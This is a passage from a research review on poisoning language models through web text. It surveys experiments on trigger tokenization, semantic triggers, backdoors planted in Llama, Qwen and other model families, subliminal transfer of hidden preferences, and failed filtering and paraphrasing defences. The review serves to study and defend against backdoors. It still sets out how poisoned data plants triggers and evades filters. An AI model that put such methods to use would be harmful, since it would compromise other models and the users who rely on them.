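In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of the Gaperon models that process such triggers. They studied attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another, in models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. In each model they compared the ten heads most important for the trigger with the ten most important for the output language. The two groups shared three to six heads, an overlap of 0.18 to 0.43 as a share of all the heads in either group. The backdoor therefore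 seems to reuse components that the model already has for choosing a language. Other developers' models also need such components, so they could plausibly learn the same switch from different tokens, but the study did not test this because the Gaperon models all come from one developer.

The experiment by Bouger and colleagues gives more direct evidence, because Qwen3 and Llama 3 have different tokenizers. Each of the eight backdoors had its own trigger of three rare words. The only backdoors the team marks as weakly learned in any of the four Qwen3 and Llama 3 models are the two that changed the output to capitals or to lower case. All four models learned the other six. If differences in how the tokenizers split the triggers often prevented learning, other payloads would probably have failed too. However, the team tested a second kind of trigger with the same payload only once, replacing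 the three words with a row of emoji in one Llama model, so the results can't fully separate the trigger's effect from the payload's. The poison also made up 1% of the examples for each backdoor, and the tokenizer might matter more when a model sees only a few hundred poisoned documents.

### What can break the match

A backdoor can fail if the trigger in a user's prompt produces different tokens from the trigger in the training text. Several ordinary features of text can cause this:

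- **Normalization.** Some developers replace unusual characters with standard ones. If a developer does this to its training data but not to users' prompts, the model learns one string and later receives another. Hu and colleagues' rare trigger consisted of unusual characters that a common form of normalization would replace.
- **Leading spaces.** Many tokenizers attach a space to the word that follows it. "Fomberil" at the very start of a prompt can then produce different tokens from the same word in the middle of a sentence.
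- **Capitals.** "fomberil", "Fomberil" and "FOMBERIL" usually produce three different sequences.
- **Rare Unicode characters.** A tokenizer may have no token for a rare character and split it into several bytes instead. Characters from different alphabets can also look identical on the screen. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) notes that tokenizers treat such look-alikes as distinct inputs, so a user who retypes a trigger by eye may enter a different one.
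- **Special tokens.** Developers reserve some tokens to mark, for example, where a user's turn begins. If a web page spells out one developer's marker, that developer's tokenizer may turn it into a single reserved token, while another's splits it into ordinary pieces.

The last problem may be less serious when the markers only surround the trigger. Most of Zhang and colleagues' attacks worked even though their poison used other models' chat formats.

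Any of these features could make a backdoor work in one developer's model and not in another's, even if both models were trained on the same documents, so a tester who tries only one spelling could miss a match. But a model may also respond to strings that merely resemble its trigger, which would make small differences matter less.

### The same triggers under two tokenizers

The closest test of how tokenizers affect a backdoor used models trained on DNA, which is written with four letters. In *Poisoning the Genome*, Koilakos, Mouratidis and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) trained two models from scratch on poisoned sequences. They used a 100-million-parameter version of Evo 2, which treats each letter as a token, and an 800-million-parameter GENERator model, which treats each block of six letters as a token.

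GENERator's tokenizer splits DNA into six-letter blocks, so the tokens for a sequence depend on where it starts relative to the block boundaries. For example, it would split the invented sequence GATTACAGGCTA into GATTAC and AGGCTA. With an extra T in front, the blocks would be TGATTA and CAGGCT, with an A left over for the next block. Evo 2's tokenizer would split the original sequence into the same twelve single letters in both cases.

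The team used three triggers, of 14, 19 and 20 letters, and trained Evo 2 and GENERator to follow each with a fixed sequence. Both models learned the two longer triggers from similar amounts of poison, at most about 1% of the training samples they had seen. For the 19-letter trigger, the success rate passed 80% when about 0.6% of the samples were poisoned in Evo 2 and about 0.55% in GENERator.

The 14-letter trigger worked in Evo 2 but never in GENERator. Koilakos and colleagues attribute the failure to the trigger's last block, which is one of the most common six-letter blocks in GENERator's training data. Normal DNA followed that block so often in training that the poison could not teach the model a different continuation. Something similar could happen in text if one developer's tokenizer ends a trigger with a very common word piece and another's does not.

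The team also changed one or two random letters in the triggers that had worked in both models:

| Trigger | Model | Still worked with one letter changed | Still worked with two changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 letters | Evo 2 | 40% | 8% |
| 19 letters | GENERator | 54% | 27% |
| 20 letters | Evo 2 | 26% | 0% |
| 20 letters | GENERator | 86% | 49% |

Two models can therefore share a trigger and still respond very differently to inputs that nearly match it. But the models also differed in size, architecture and training data, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference was due to their tokenizers. DNA also has no spelling variants or synonyms, which limits what the experiment can show about web text.

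### How precisely models recognize a string

Results are mixed on whether backdoors in language models respond only to the exact trigger. After some clean training, the Pythia model that Souly and colleagues backdoored almost stopped reacting to strings that looked like the trigger. They also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned. This model complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and none that lacked it, but similar-looking strings still set off the backdoor about 7% of the time (reported as a near-trigger accuracy of 93%). The team does not report how many answers it sampled per request.

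*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports much lower precision. In backdoored versions of Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, trigger words other than the original also set off the payload, and the trigger's position hardly mattered. Perhaps those models had learned to react to any odd insertion. Ordinary web text contains many odd words followed by normal text, which might explain why clean pretraining made the Pythia model more precise.

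The trigger also affects precision. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) compares two triggers in the same model family. (A LoRA adapter is a small set of extra weights that developers can train without changing the rest of the model.) One trigger cited an internet standard, and the model learned to respond to a single distinctive token in it, so many other phrases containing that token also set off the backdoor. The other trigger was longer and had no rare token, and the model responded only to close variants of it. The longer trigger had an average success rate of 79%, compared with 100% for the shorter one.

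The same trigger could work differently in different developers' models, because a string that is one distinctive token in one vocabulary may be several common tokens in another. One model might then respond to many similar phrases and the other only to the original. No one appears to have tested this by using the same text trigger with two tokenizers.

Models can also respond to part of a trigger. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) tested several models with a film character's two-word name as the trigger. Either word alone had some effect, but the full name in the right order worked best. Replacing one word with another of similar meaning could also set off the backdoor, so even a lexical trigger can depend partly on meaning.

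### Triggers made of syntax or style

Research on syntactic and stylistic triggers began with classifiers, models that sort text into categories such as positive and negative reviews. Two 2021 studies by Qi and colleagues, *Hidden Killer* and *Mind the Style of Text*, are the usual starting points, and *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) summarizes both. *Hidden Killer* used a model to paraphrase training examples into an uncommon sentence structure that opened with a subordinate clause. *Mind the Style of Text* used a model to rewrite examples in the style of poetry or the Bible, and the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time.

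That figure may overstate the backdoor's effect. *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (2022) suggests that changing a text's style can also change its correct label. If a positive review no longer sounds positive in biblical prose, even a clean classifier may label it negative, and the test would count this as a successful attack. *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (2024) describes triggers based on syntax or style as less effective than single-word triggers.

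A style might work as a trigger for one developer's model but not for another's. *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (2023) notes that a style's strength as a trigger depends on how much it differs from the ordinary text in the dataset. Developers mix their data differently, so a style that is rare in one corpus may be common in another. A sentence structure that is unusual in a small set of reviews may occur millions of times on the web, nearly always without the payload.

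Stylistic triggers would probably survive rewriting even less often than string triggers, because a rewriter that turns every page into encyclopedic prose is meant to replace the style and removes an odd word only incidentally. Graf and colleagues tested only string triggers, so this is an inference.

A backdoor triggered by writing style can also target people instead of prompts. Souly and colleagues point out that it could respond to a way of writing shared by members of one socio-economic group. Those users would trigger it without typing anything unusual, and a tester who writes differently might never see it.

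### Triggers made of meaning

Researchers have recently planted semantic triggers in large language models, mostly through fine-tuning. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* studies virtual prompt injection, in which an attacker poisons a model's instruction examples so that the model gives slanted answers on a chosen topic.

A semantic trigger has no exact form, so which inputs activate it depends on what the model learned to treat as similar. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model that abandoned the user's request and quoted a villain when the user wrote obsessively about a particular series of novels. About half of the backdoor training examples were near misses, such as calm questions about the same novels, paired with normal answers.

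A detector based on the model's internal activity still gave strong signals for these neighbouring subjects. The signal was 6.1 standard deviations above the level for harmless prompts when a prompt mentioned the novels calmly, and 5.0 above it when a prompt was obsessive about some other series. The detector doesn't measure the model's answers, so these results don't show that the backdoor fired on near misses. But they suggest that the model didn't sharply separate the trigger from similar prompts internally, even after training designed to make it do so. Poisoned web documents might contain no such near misses, which could leave the boundary even less certain.

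Time can also serve as a semantic trigger. Souly and colleagues mention earlier studies of backdoors that respond to events after a model's release. Developers stop collecting data at different dates, so one model's training data could cover an event that another's doesn't. A trigger based on "the future" could therefore start at a different date for each developer's model.

### The trade-off between strings and meanings

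An exact string gives different models the same target, but rewriting often destroys it. A meaning is more likely to survive rewording, but each model may draw its boundary in a different place. The evidence for these claims is uneven:

| Question | Exact string | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Does the trigger survive rewriting? | Measured: it remained in 6.7% of documents with harmful questions | Inferred from plain claims, which remained in 65.3% |
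| Can different model families learn it from the same poison? | Measured for Qwen3 and Llama 3, with poison fed in directly | Not measured |
| Do different models draw the same boundary around it? | Measured only in DNA models, where the boundaries differed | Inferred from how models generalize |

The comparison in the first row is indirect because the claims had no trigger. For a semantic backdoor to survive paraphrasing, the document must keep the triggering subject, the payload, and the connection between them. A paraphrase could keep the subject but omit the payload, and training on the document would then no longer plant the backdoor.

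Different boundaries would also make it harder to describe how closely two models' backdoors match. Suppose two models each show the payload on 600 of 1,000 questions about bicycle repair, with one answer drawn per question. Their success rates are identical, but they could share all 600 questions or as few as 200 (600 + 600 − 1,000). A tester can put an exact string into every prompt and compare the rates, but when the trigger is a meaning, the tester also has to compare which questions set off each model.

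## Experiments that put the same poison into different model families

Several teams have trained models from different developers on the same poisoned data and compared what the models learned. The poison worked well across model families when its content was readable, as in a passage that changes language after a trigger, but poorly when it relied on quirks shared only by models with a common starting point.

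### Eight backdoors in Qwen3 and Llama 3

Bouger and colleagues ran the experiment closest to web poisoning, in which they put eight backdoors into Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3 models. They continued the base models' pretraining for 50 steps on passages from FineWeb-Edu, in batches of 1,024 sequences. At 1% poison for each backdoor, every model saw about 500 poisoned examples per backdoor if each example filled one sequence. That is close to the 250 to 500 poisoned documents in the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues, but the poisoned share of the training data was thousands of times higher because the models read so little clean text.

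To test a backdoor, the team added its trigger to 1,000 new passages and had the model continue each passage once, always choosing the most probable next token. In the table, "weak" marks backdoors the team flagged as weakly learned.

| Payload | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Qwen3, 1.7 billion | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Qwen3, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch to French | Learned | Learned | Learned | Learned |
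| Switch to German | Learned | Learned | Learned | Learned |
| Positive tone | Learned | Learned | Learned | Learned |
| Negative tone | Learned | Learned | Learned | Learned |
| A fixed sentence (two backdoors) | Learned | Learned | Learned | Learned |
| Only capitals | Weak | Weak | Learned | Learned |
| Only lower case | Weak | Weak | Learned | Weak |

The small Llama model's results matched those of the small Qwen model but not those of the large Llama model, so size seems to have mattered at least as much as family. The labels used for these results are coarse, though, and two models that both learned a backdoor could still have different success rates. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the French trigger and the two fixed-sentence triggers worked on nearly every prompt.

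The results for capitals and lower case are harder to interpret. The team counted a continuation as a success only if every letter had the right case, so one stray capital would fail the lower-case test. But a clean model would sometimes pass that test, because a 25-token continuation from the middle of an English sentence may contain no capitals.

#### Removing one backdoor can remove another

Bouger and colleagues mainly studied how removing one backdoor affects the others. They trained each model for 20 more steps on text in which one trigger was followed by ordinary writing, then tested all eight triggers again. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one. Removing one of the fixed-sentence backdoors left the French one almost unchanged. Training for 20 steps on clean text without triggers had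 no effect on the backdoors.

In both Llama and Qwen models, removing one backdoor tended to suppress another when the two removals changed the model's internal activity in similar ways. The average rank correlations were between 0.87 and 0.95 in the four models. The fixed-sentence backdoors behaved differently from the rest in both families and in the Gaperon models.

Two models trained on the same poisoned documents could have different backdoors by the time they are released. If one developer finds a backdoor and trains its model to ignore the trigger, that training may also remove a backdoor the developer never knew about. The other developer's model would still have both.

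### Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 and GPT-3.5 Turbo

Souly and colleagues fine-tuned two finished chatbots on poisoned data: Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 Instruct and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Both learned the backdoor from a few dozen poisoned examples, and the number of those examples mattered more than their share of the fine-tuning data.

The exact thresholds are weak evidence of which family is more vulnerable. The learning rate alone changed GPT-3.5 Turbo's threshold by a factor of more than four, so a difference between the two chatbots could come from their training settings. Outsiders also cannot match those settings properly, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, as Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) note in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*.

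### Preferences hidden in ordinary answers

In the experiments above, the poisoned examples show the payload openly. *Phantom Transfer* tested whether a preference can pass between model families when the training text barely hints at it. The team had one model, the teacher, answer general instructions from Alpaca, a public collection of 52,000. They gave the teacher one hidden prompt to favour Catholicism, Stalin, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, and another to be concise. They then discarded answers that contained words related to the target or that a second model flagged as favourable to it. The remaining text looked like short, ordinary answers, such as a temperature conversion.

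The teachers were Gemma 3 from Google and GPT-4.1 from OpenAI. The team fine-tuned four separate student models on the teachers' answers: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2. They then asked each student 50 versions of a question such as "Name your favourite country" and counted how often it named the target. A broader measure also counted closely related answers, such as Christianity for Catholicism. The planted preference appeared in nearly all combinations of teacher, student and target, while models trained on clean answers scored near zero. The clearest exception was the Stalin data written by GPT-4.1, perhaps because that model would not adopt the role.

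The team later trained models from three developers on the same sets of 20,000 answers written by Gemma 3. The table shows how often each model named the target. Models trained on clean answers never named it.

| Student | Developer | Reagan | Catholicism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, 12 billion | Google | 6% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Meta | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | Alibaba | 96% | 12% |

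All the figures are multiples of 2%, which suggests that each model answered each of the 50 questions once. The 6% for Gemma 4 would then be three answers, too few to rule out chance.

No model was the most vulnerable to every target. Qwen3 picked up the preference for Reagan most strongly and the one for Catholicism least. Gemma 4 comes from the same developer as the teacher but had the lowest rate for Reagan, so sharing a developer with the teacher did not make a model more susceptible. Testing only one target could therefore give a misleading idea of how similarly two developers' models respond to the same poison.

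#### Filtering and paraphrasing

The team then tried to clean the data before training. In one test, they gave a model the target and an explanation of how they had produced the data, and had it look for suspicious examples. In another, they had a model paraphrase every answer. For comparison, they also removed a random 10% of the examples. The table shows how often the students named the target after training on Gemma 3's answers.

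| Target | Student | Random 10% removed | Informed filter | Every answer paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | GPT-4.1 | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Catholicism | GPT-4.1 Mini | 66% | 46% | 32% |
| Reagan | GPT-4.1 | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Reagan | GPT-4.1 Mini | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| Stalin | GPT-4.1 | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| Stalin | GPT-4.1 Mini | 59% | 55% | 22% |
| United Kingdom | GPT-4.1 | 50% | 56% | 44% |
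| United Kingdom | GPT-4.1 Mini | 36% | 32% | 52% |

The informed filter flagged at most 5.8% of the examples, and most of the effect remained. Paraphrasing lowered the average rate from 57% to 39% in GPT-4.1 and from 60% to 33% in GPT-4.1 Mini. These drops are larger than the team suggests when it calls the reductions from both methods marginal. Still, these preferences survived rewording much better than trigger strings did in the web-page test by Graf and colleagues.

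The same kind of filter caught every poisoned example in a conventional backdoor dataset, where each example contained an odd string. If a developer ran such a filter on web text, it would probably find the invented word in the bicycle post just as easily.

#### A version with a trigger

*Phantom Transfer* also includes a backdoor. The team had Gemma 3 reword 25,000 instructions while favouring a former US president, and answer them while favouring Catholicism. They filtered out direct references to both subjects and mixed the result with 25,000 clean examples. After training on this data, all four student models named Catholicism more often when a question mentioned that president than when it mentioned an unrelated subject. Mentioning the United States also had an effect, but a smaller one.

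Several model families can therefore learn a loosely semantic trigger from the same fine-tuning data. The students responded to a name that the filters had removed from their training examples, so they cannot just have memorized a string. But the method was unreliable, and the backdoor worked much worse when the team swapped the trigger and the payload.

#### Doubts about the mechanism

The team does not know which features of the text transmit the preference. They suggest that models learn similar associations in pretraining, so that certain wording is linked to the same subject in every family. This would fit their findings that the preference often survived paraphrasing and that it passed on more strongly through open-ended requests, which leave more freedom in wording, than through factual questions.

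The team also had Gemma 3 write answers while they pushed its internal activity in a direction associated with the target. These answers openly favoured the target and were not filtered, yet students trained on them mostly scored below 20% even on the broader measure, a result the team describes as confusing.

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, found that the original filter had missed some readable hints. About one in 200 examples contained a word from their list of words that suggest Catholicism without naming it, such as "grace" and "reverence". A different filtering model rejected about half of a sample of these examples, compared with 2% of the others. When they regenerated the data with this model as the filter, students named Catholicism about half as often in one setup, which they ran once. Subtle hints therefore seem to explain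 part of the transfer between families, since such words have similar associations for every model.

### Subliminal learning usually needs a shared starting model

*Phantom Transfer* grew out of research on subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) describes the original setup and repeats part of it. A teacher model with a planted preference, such as a liking for owls, generates unrelated data, such as number sequences. A student model trained on the numbers then often names owls as its favourite animal.

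Cloud and colleagues found that this transfer largely required the teacher and student to start from the same model. Their explanation is that giving the teacher a preference changes its weights, which also affects the numbers it writes. A student with the same starting weights can best imitate those effects by changing its weights in a similar way, so it acquires the preference too. In a model with different weights, the same numbers may have no connection to owls.

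A small image experiment, which Feng and colleagues repeated, shows that a network can learn a skill from data that contains no examples of it. One network learned to recognize handwritten digits and also had three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. A second network, which started from the same initial weights, trained only to match the first network's extra outputs on images of random noise, and it also learned to recognize digits.

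#### Transfer between families

Later tests showed some subliminal transfer between different models, but it was much weaker. Feng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Llama model on one million number sequences generated by a copy of the Qwen model that favored cats. The Qwen student then named cats in 57% to 80% of 1,000 answers, depending on the training settings, while the Llama student did so in only a few percent. The effect on Llama is probably real, because before training the model named cats in none of 1,000 answers.

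*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested smaller models and varied the starting weights, the order of the pretraining data, the corpus, the size and the architecture. Some transfer remained in every case. When the teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students had a stronger preference than any matching clean student, compared with 14% between Pythia and OLMo models. Among those students, the typical increase was 35.3 percentage points for identical Pythia models and 2.5 between Pythia and OLMo. Swapping the teacher and student could also change the result considerably.

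A skill may be harder than a preference to pass from one model to another. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen model trained to count letters wrote answers to ordinary instructions. A Nemotron model trained on those answers counted letters correctly 9.5% of the time, almost the same as the 9.3% for a student trained on an unmodified teacher's answers.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) compared two OLMo 3 models built on the same base, one for ordinary instructions and one for longer reasoning. A direction in one model's internal activity that represented a preference also helped predict the numbers that the other wrote under that preference. This did not work between model families. Numbers written by one model would therefore mainly threaten developers who build on the same base, since separately pretrained models would be unlikely to match strongly.

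#### Backdoors and training methods

Subliminal learning can pass a backdoor from a teacher to a student built on the same model. Feng and colleagues repeated an experiment from *Beyond Owls* in which a Qwen teacher answered in French if a question contained a woman's name. Students built on the same Qwen model learned the backdoor from the teacher's predictions on number sequences when the team trained a LoRA adapter. Training all the weights did not transfer it at any learning rate they tried.

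Nief and colleagues had argued that subliminal learning exists only because of LoRA, and they found none in Llama 3.1. Feng and colleagues showed that animal preferences can also pass to a student when all its weights are trained, but this took up to a million number sequences, compared with 10,000 when only a small adapter is trained. Pretraining changes all the weights, and web poisoning supplies very little poisoned data, so subliminal learning seems poorly suited to it. Sharing a starting model also doesn't guarantee transfer, since Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no effect when Ministral, a model from the French company Mistral, learned from a copy of itself.

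### Earlier work on image models

Researchers studied transfer between architectures in image classifiers before they studied it in chatbots. In many attacks on classifiers, the attacker uses one network to calculate tiny changes to training images, which make another network trained on them misclassify a chosen picture. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild et al., 2021) tested several attacks under the same conditions, including cases where the victim's architecture differed from the one used to design the poison. It found that success depended heavily on such details, so an attack that worked in its original test could fail in a more realistic one.

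This history is a reason for caution mainly about poison that an attacker fits to a particular network. A document that shows a trigger followed by German text relies on a pattern that any capable language model can learn. Bouaziz and colleagues fitted their marker texts to one model, but the texts also worked in similar models, so they fall between these two cases.

### What the experiments held fixed

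| Experiment | Held fixed | Varied | Starting models | Poisoned share of examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouger and colleagues | Poison, clean text and training settings | Family and size | Base models | 1% for each backdoor |
| Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning tests | General method of poisoning | Developer and fine-tuning system | Finished chatbots | 10% in one Llama test |
| *Phantom Transfer*, three added students | Training answers and number of passes | Developer and size | Finished chatbots | 100% |
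| Feng and colleagues, Qwen and Llama | Number sequences and training settings | Family | Finished chatbots | 100% |
| Tang and colleagues | Method of planting and passing on a preference | Starting weights, data order, corpus, size and architecture | Small base models | 100% |

All of these teams trained the models directly on the poison, so no crawler, quality filter or deduplication step could make one model's training data differ from another's. The experiments therefore test the second condition for a matching backdoor, that both models learn the link between trigger and payload, but not whether enough poisoned documents would reach both developers.

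These experiments also provide little evidence about whether the link would survive both developers' post-training. Most of them started from chatbots that had already been post-trained, and Bouger and colleagues tested base models soon after poisoning them. In each case the poison was among the last things the model learned, whereas a model would usually learn from a poisoned web page before most or all of its post-training.

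## Behaviours that many deployed models picked up from web text

Researchers who train Llama and Qwen models on the same poisoned documents know exactly what they gave each model. With released models, they can only observe a behaviour and work backwards to the text that may have caused it. But released models have been through complete training pipelines, so if web text has given several of them the same unusual behaviour, that text got through several developers' crawling and filtering.

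*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) suggests that models behave alike partly because their developers draw on overlapping web text, much of it from Common Crawl. A behaviour that two developers' models share has at least three other explanations.

| Explanation | What would point to it |
|---|---|
| Similar web text | Base models show the behaviour without web search, and models trained without that text do not |
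| One model's output in another's training data | The behaviour appears only in models newer than its source, along with the source's wording and mistakes |
| Similar post-training data | Base models lack the behaviour and acquire it during fine-tuning |
| Web search at the time of use | Chatbots repeat a page within days of its publication and stop when search is off |

The first two explanations overlap, because the web now contains a lot of text that chatbots wrote.

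### Similar answers to open questions

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They measured how similar the answers were using an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Unrelated answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2, and identical ones would score 1. The average score for answers from two different models to the same request ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some of the same phrases to advertise a phone case. The team says the causes are unclear but suggests shared data or text written by other models as possible explanations.

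Much of this similarity comes from answering the same request. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to one request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity between these answers was 0.70 to 0.72, about the same as the lowest averages between models.

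Some extra similarity remained. In one of the original tests, 61% of pairs scored above 0.8, compared with 20% to 32% of pairs with different ideas. But the 61% comes from repeated answers by the same model, so it doesn't show how much extra similarity there is between different developers' models.

The models' preference for certain ideas is clearer. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers compared it to a river. But people have made that comparison since antiquity, and nobody has measured how often people today would choose it. The team tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but suspected that chatbots had written most of them.

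#### Similar content in different words

Qiu, Hu and colleagues compared 18 models on 25 measures in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026). They scaled each measure so that 1 means two models differ no more than repeated answers from one model do, and 0 means they differ as much as randomly paired answers. Overall meaning scored 0.905, but one measure of shared wording scored 0.341, and the way answers open scored 0.115.

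Whether models are becoming more alike also depends on the measure. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) tested 68 models from 12 providers, released between March 2023 and July 2026. When asked for unusual uses of everyday objects, models from different providers gave increasingly similar answers. The average distance in meaning between their answers fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On the 100 requests from *Artificial Hivemind*, that distance fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32.

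Qiu and colleagues also found that overall meaning converged among 15 models released between 2024 and 2026. But the models moved apart on 14 of the 21 measures where the distance between them clearly changed. The two studies therefore don't conflict, although neither can separate the effect of shared web text from the effect of training on other models' output.

#### Habits that start before post-training

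Base models give better evidence about web text because they have had no post-training. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) asked three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to complete metaphors. The prompt opened with a friendly phrase an assistant might use. The table shows each model's most common comparison in 100 completions per topic.

| Topic | Llama 3.1 | OLMo 3 | Qwen3 |
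|---|---|---|---|
| Time | River, 87% | Thief, 85% | Thief, 76% |
| Doubt | Shadow, 51% | Shadow, 30% | Shadow, 37% |
| Language | Bridge, 21% | Bridge, 56% | Bridge, 43% |
| Nostalgia | Time machine, 30% | Blanket, 31% | Ghost, 16% |
| Hope | Light, 33% | Candle, 29% | Lighthouse, 34% |

All three models preferred the same metaphor for doubt and for language, so similar post-training cannot be the only reason that developers' models resemble one another. But the preference depended on the prompt, and the metaphors for time varied much more when the prompt was plainer.

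The team also tested whether fine-tuning could add a new preference. Llama 3.1 did not start using a comparison of time to a sandwich when it appeared once among about 1,000 fine-tuning examples, but it did when the example was repeated five to seven times. A single example was enough to strengthen a comparison the model already tended to use. This suggests that fine-tuning often brings out habits from pretraining, at least when the fine-tuning set is small.

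The experiment cannot show where these habits came from, because Fortier and colleagues did not analyse the models' corpora in detail. In a preliminary check, how often a comparison appeared in pretraining text did not by itself predict the models' preferences. The base models may also have learned from chatbot conversations in their pretraining text, which the team considers possible for Qwen3.

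### Shared wrong answers

Two models that know the same facts will give many of the same correct answers, so shared mistakes are more informative. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used existing results from two collections of multiple-choice tests to count how often two models chose the same wrong option on questions they both got wrong.

| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
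|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company agreed more, but so did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies.

Models also chose the same wrong answers in other tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. If the models had chosen at random, about 23% would have picked the most popular wrong answer. The actual share varied widely between questions and reached 100% on some. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

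These comparisons with random choice exaggerate the evidence for shared training text, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Even people who had read different textbooks would choose the same wrong answer if only one looked plausible. This could also explain why accurate models agree more, since the questions they still get wrong may be the most misleading ones. Comparing the models' wrong answers with people's would help to separate the effect of shared training text from that of tempting options.

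Some agreement between models probably comes from a closer connection than similar web text. In the data that Kim and colleagues used, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The team knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. Agreement that close would be surprising if the models had only been trained on similar web pages, and it suggests that one was built on the other or trained on its answers.

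### Why a common habit is weaker evidence than a common trigger

A model can learn a habit from far more documents than anyone could plant. If a million web pages compare time to a river and two developers each keep 1% of them, each developer has 10,000 examples of the comparison.

If someone put an invented trigger on 1,000 pages, the same two developers would each keep about ten of them, far fewer than the 250 that planted a gibberish backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. Models may therefore not share a backdoor even if they share thousands of habits.

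A shared trigger would also be hard to explain without a common source, whereas models can pick up a popular metaphor in many ways, including from post-training examples. Rare phrases, like the canary strings that several models recite, are therefore better evidence that particular documents reached several developers than common habits are.

### Phrases traced to particular documents

#### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

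The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" has no scientific meaning and seems to have come from two accidents. In a 1959 paper that Retraction Watch (2025) discusses, "vegetative" stands in one column and "electron microscopy" in the next. Gizmodo reports that software that digitized papers from that decade ran the columns together. The phrase later appeared in papers from 2017 and 2019, apparently through a mistranslation of "scanning electron microscopy", a real technique. According to the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" look similar.

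The researchers who traced the phrase also tested language models. According to the AI Incident Database's summary of their result, GPT-3, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 may reproduce it.

GPT-3 probably learned the phrase from scanned or published papers, because it could not search the web and dates from 2020, before chatbot-written text was common. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 could have learned it from the same papers or from later ones written with a chatbot's help. Post-training is an unlikely source for any of the three models, since developers would have little reason to write examples about a technique that doesn't exist.

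The phrase is good evidence that rare text can reach more than one developer. The ADM+S Centre counted only 22 papers that contained it, though there may be many copies of each. Freethink lists Common Crawl, Wikipedia, Reddit and research papers as possible routes into a model. The researchers could not tell which route the phrase took, partly because OpenAI and many other developers do not disclose their training data (*A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, reprinted in Information for Practice).

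#### A news article and a press release

A long text is easier to trace than a phrase. For DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), investigators at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, gave the base version of Llama 3.1 405B the opening of a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT. The article made a false claim about biological laboratories in Ukraine. The model continued the article almost word for word, and did the same with a press release from a Chinese state broadcaster.

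The model almost certainly picked this up in training, because a base model does not search the web. Common Crawl had archived the RT article at least 17 times in 2023, before the model's training data ended, but Meta may have got the text from another site that copied it. The investigators did not test other developers' models.

DFRLab could not get Meta's model to reproduce text from Reliable Russian News, a site that belongs to a Russian influence campaign, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages. DFRLab concludes that a page in the archive is not necessarily in the training data. That is true, but failing to reproduce the text, like failing to reproduce a canary string, is weak evidence that Meta left the site out.

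#### Models that name the wrong maker

If a chatbot says that another company built it, its developer may have trained it on output from that company's chatbot, or its web training text may have included published conversations in which that chatbot introduced itself. The difference matters for poisoning because only the second explanation involves text that outsiders could have placed.

If the base model also names the wrong company as its developer, the mistake probably came from pretraining text. If the mistake appears only after fine-tuning, post-training data is the more likely source. This test is not conclusive, because fine-tuning can bring out something the model learned in pretraining. Mistaken identity is also a poor stand-in for a backdoor trigger, because the web contains a great many conversations with popular chatbots.

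### The Pravda network

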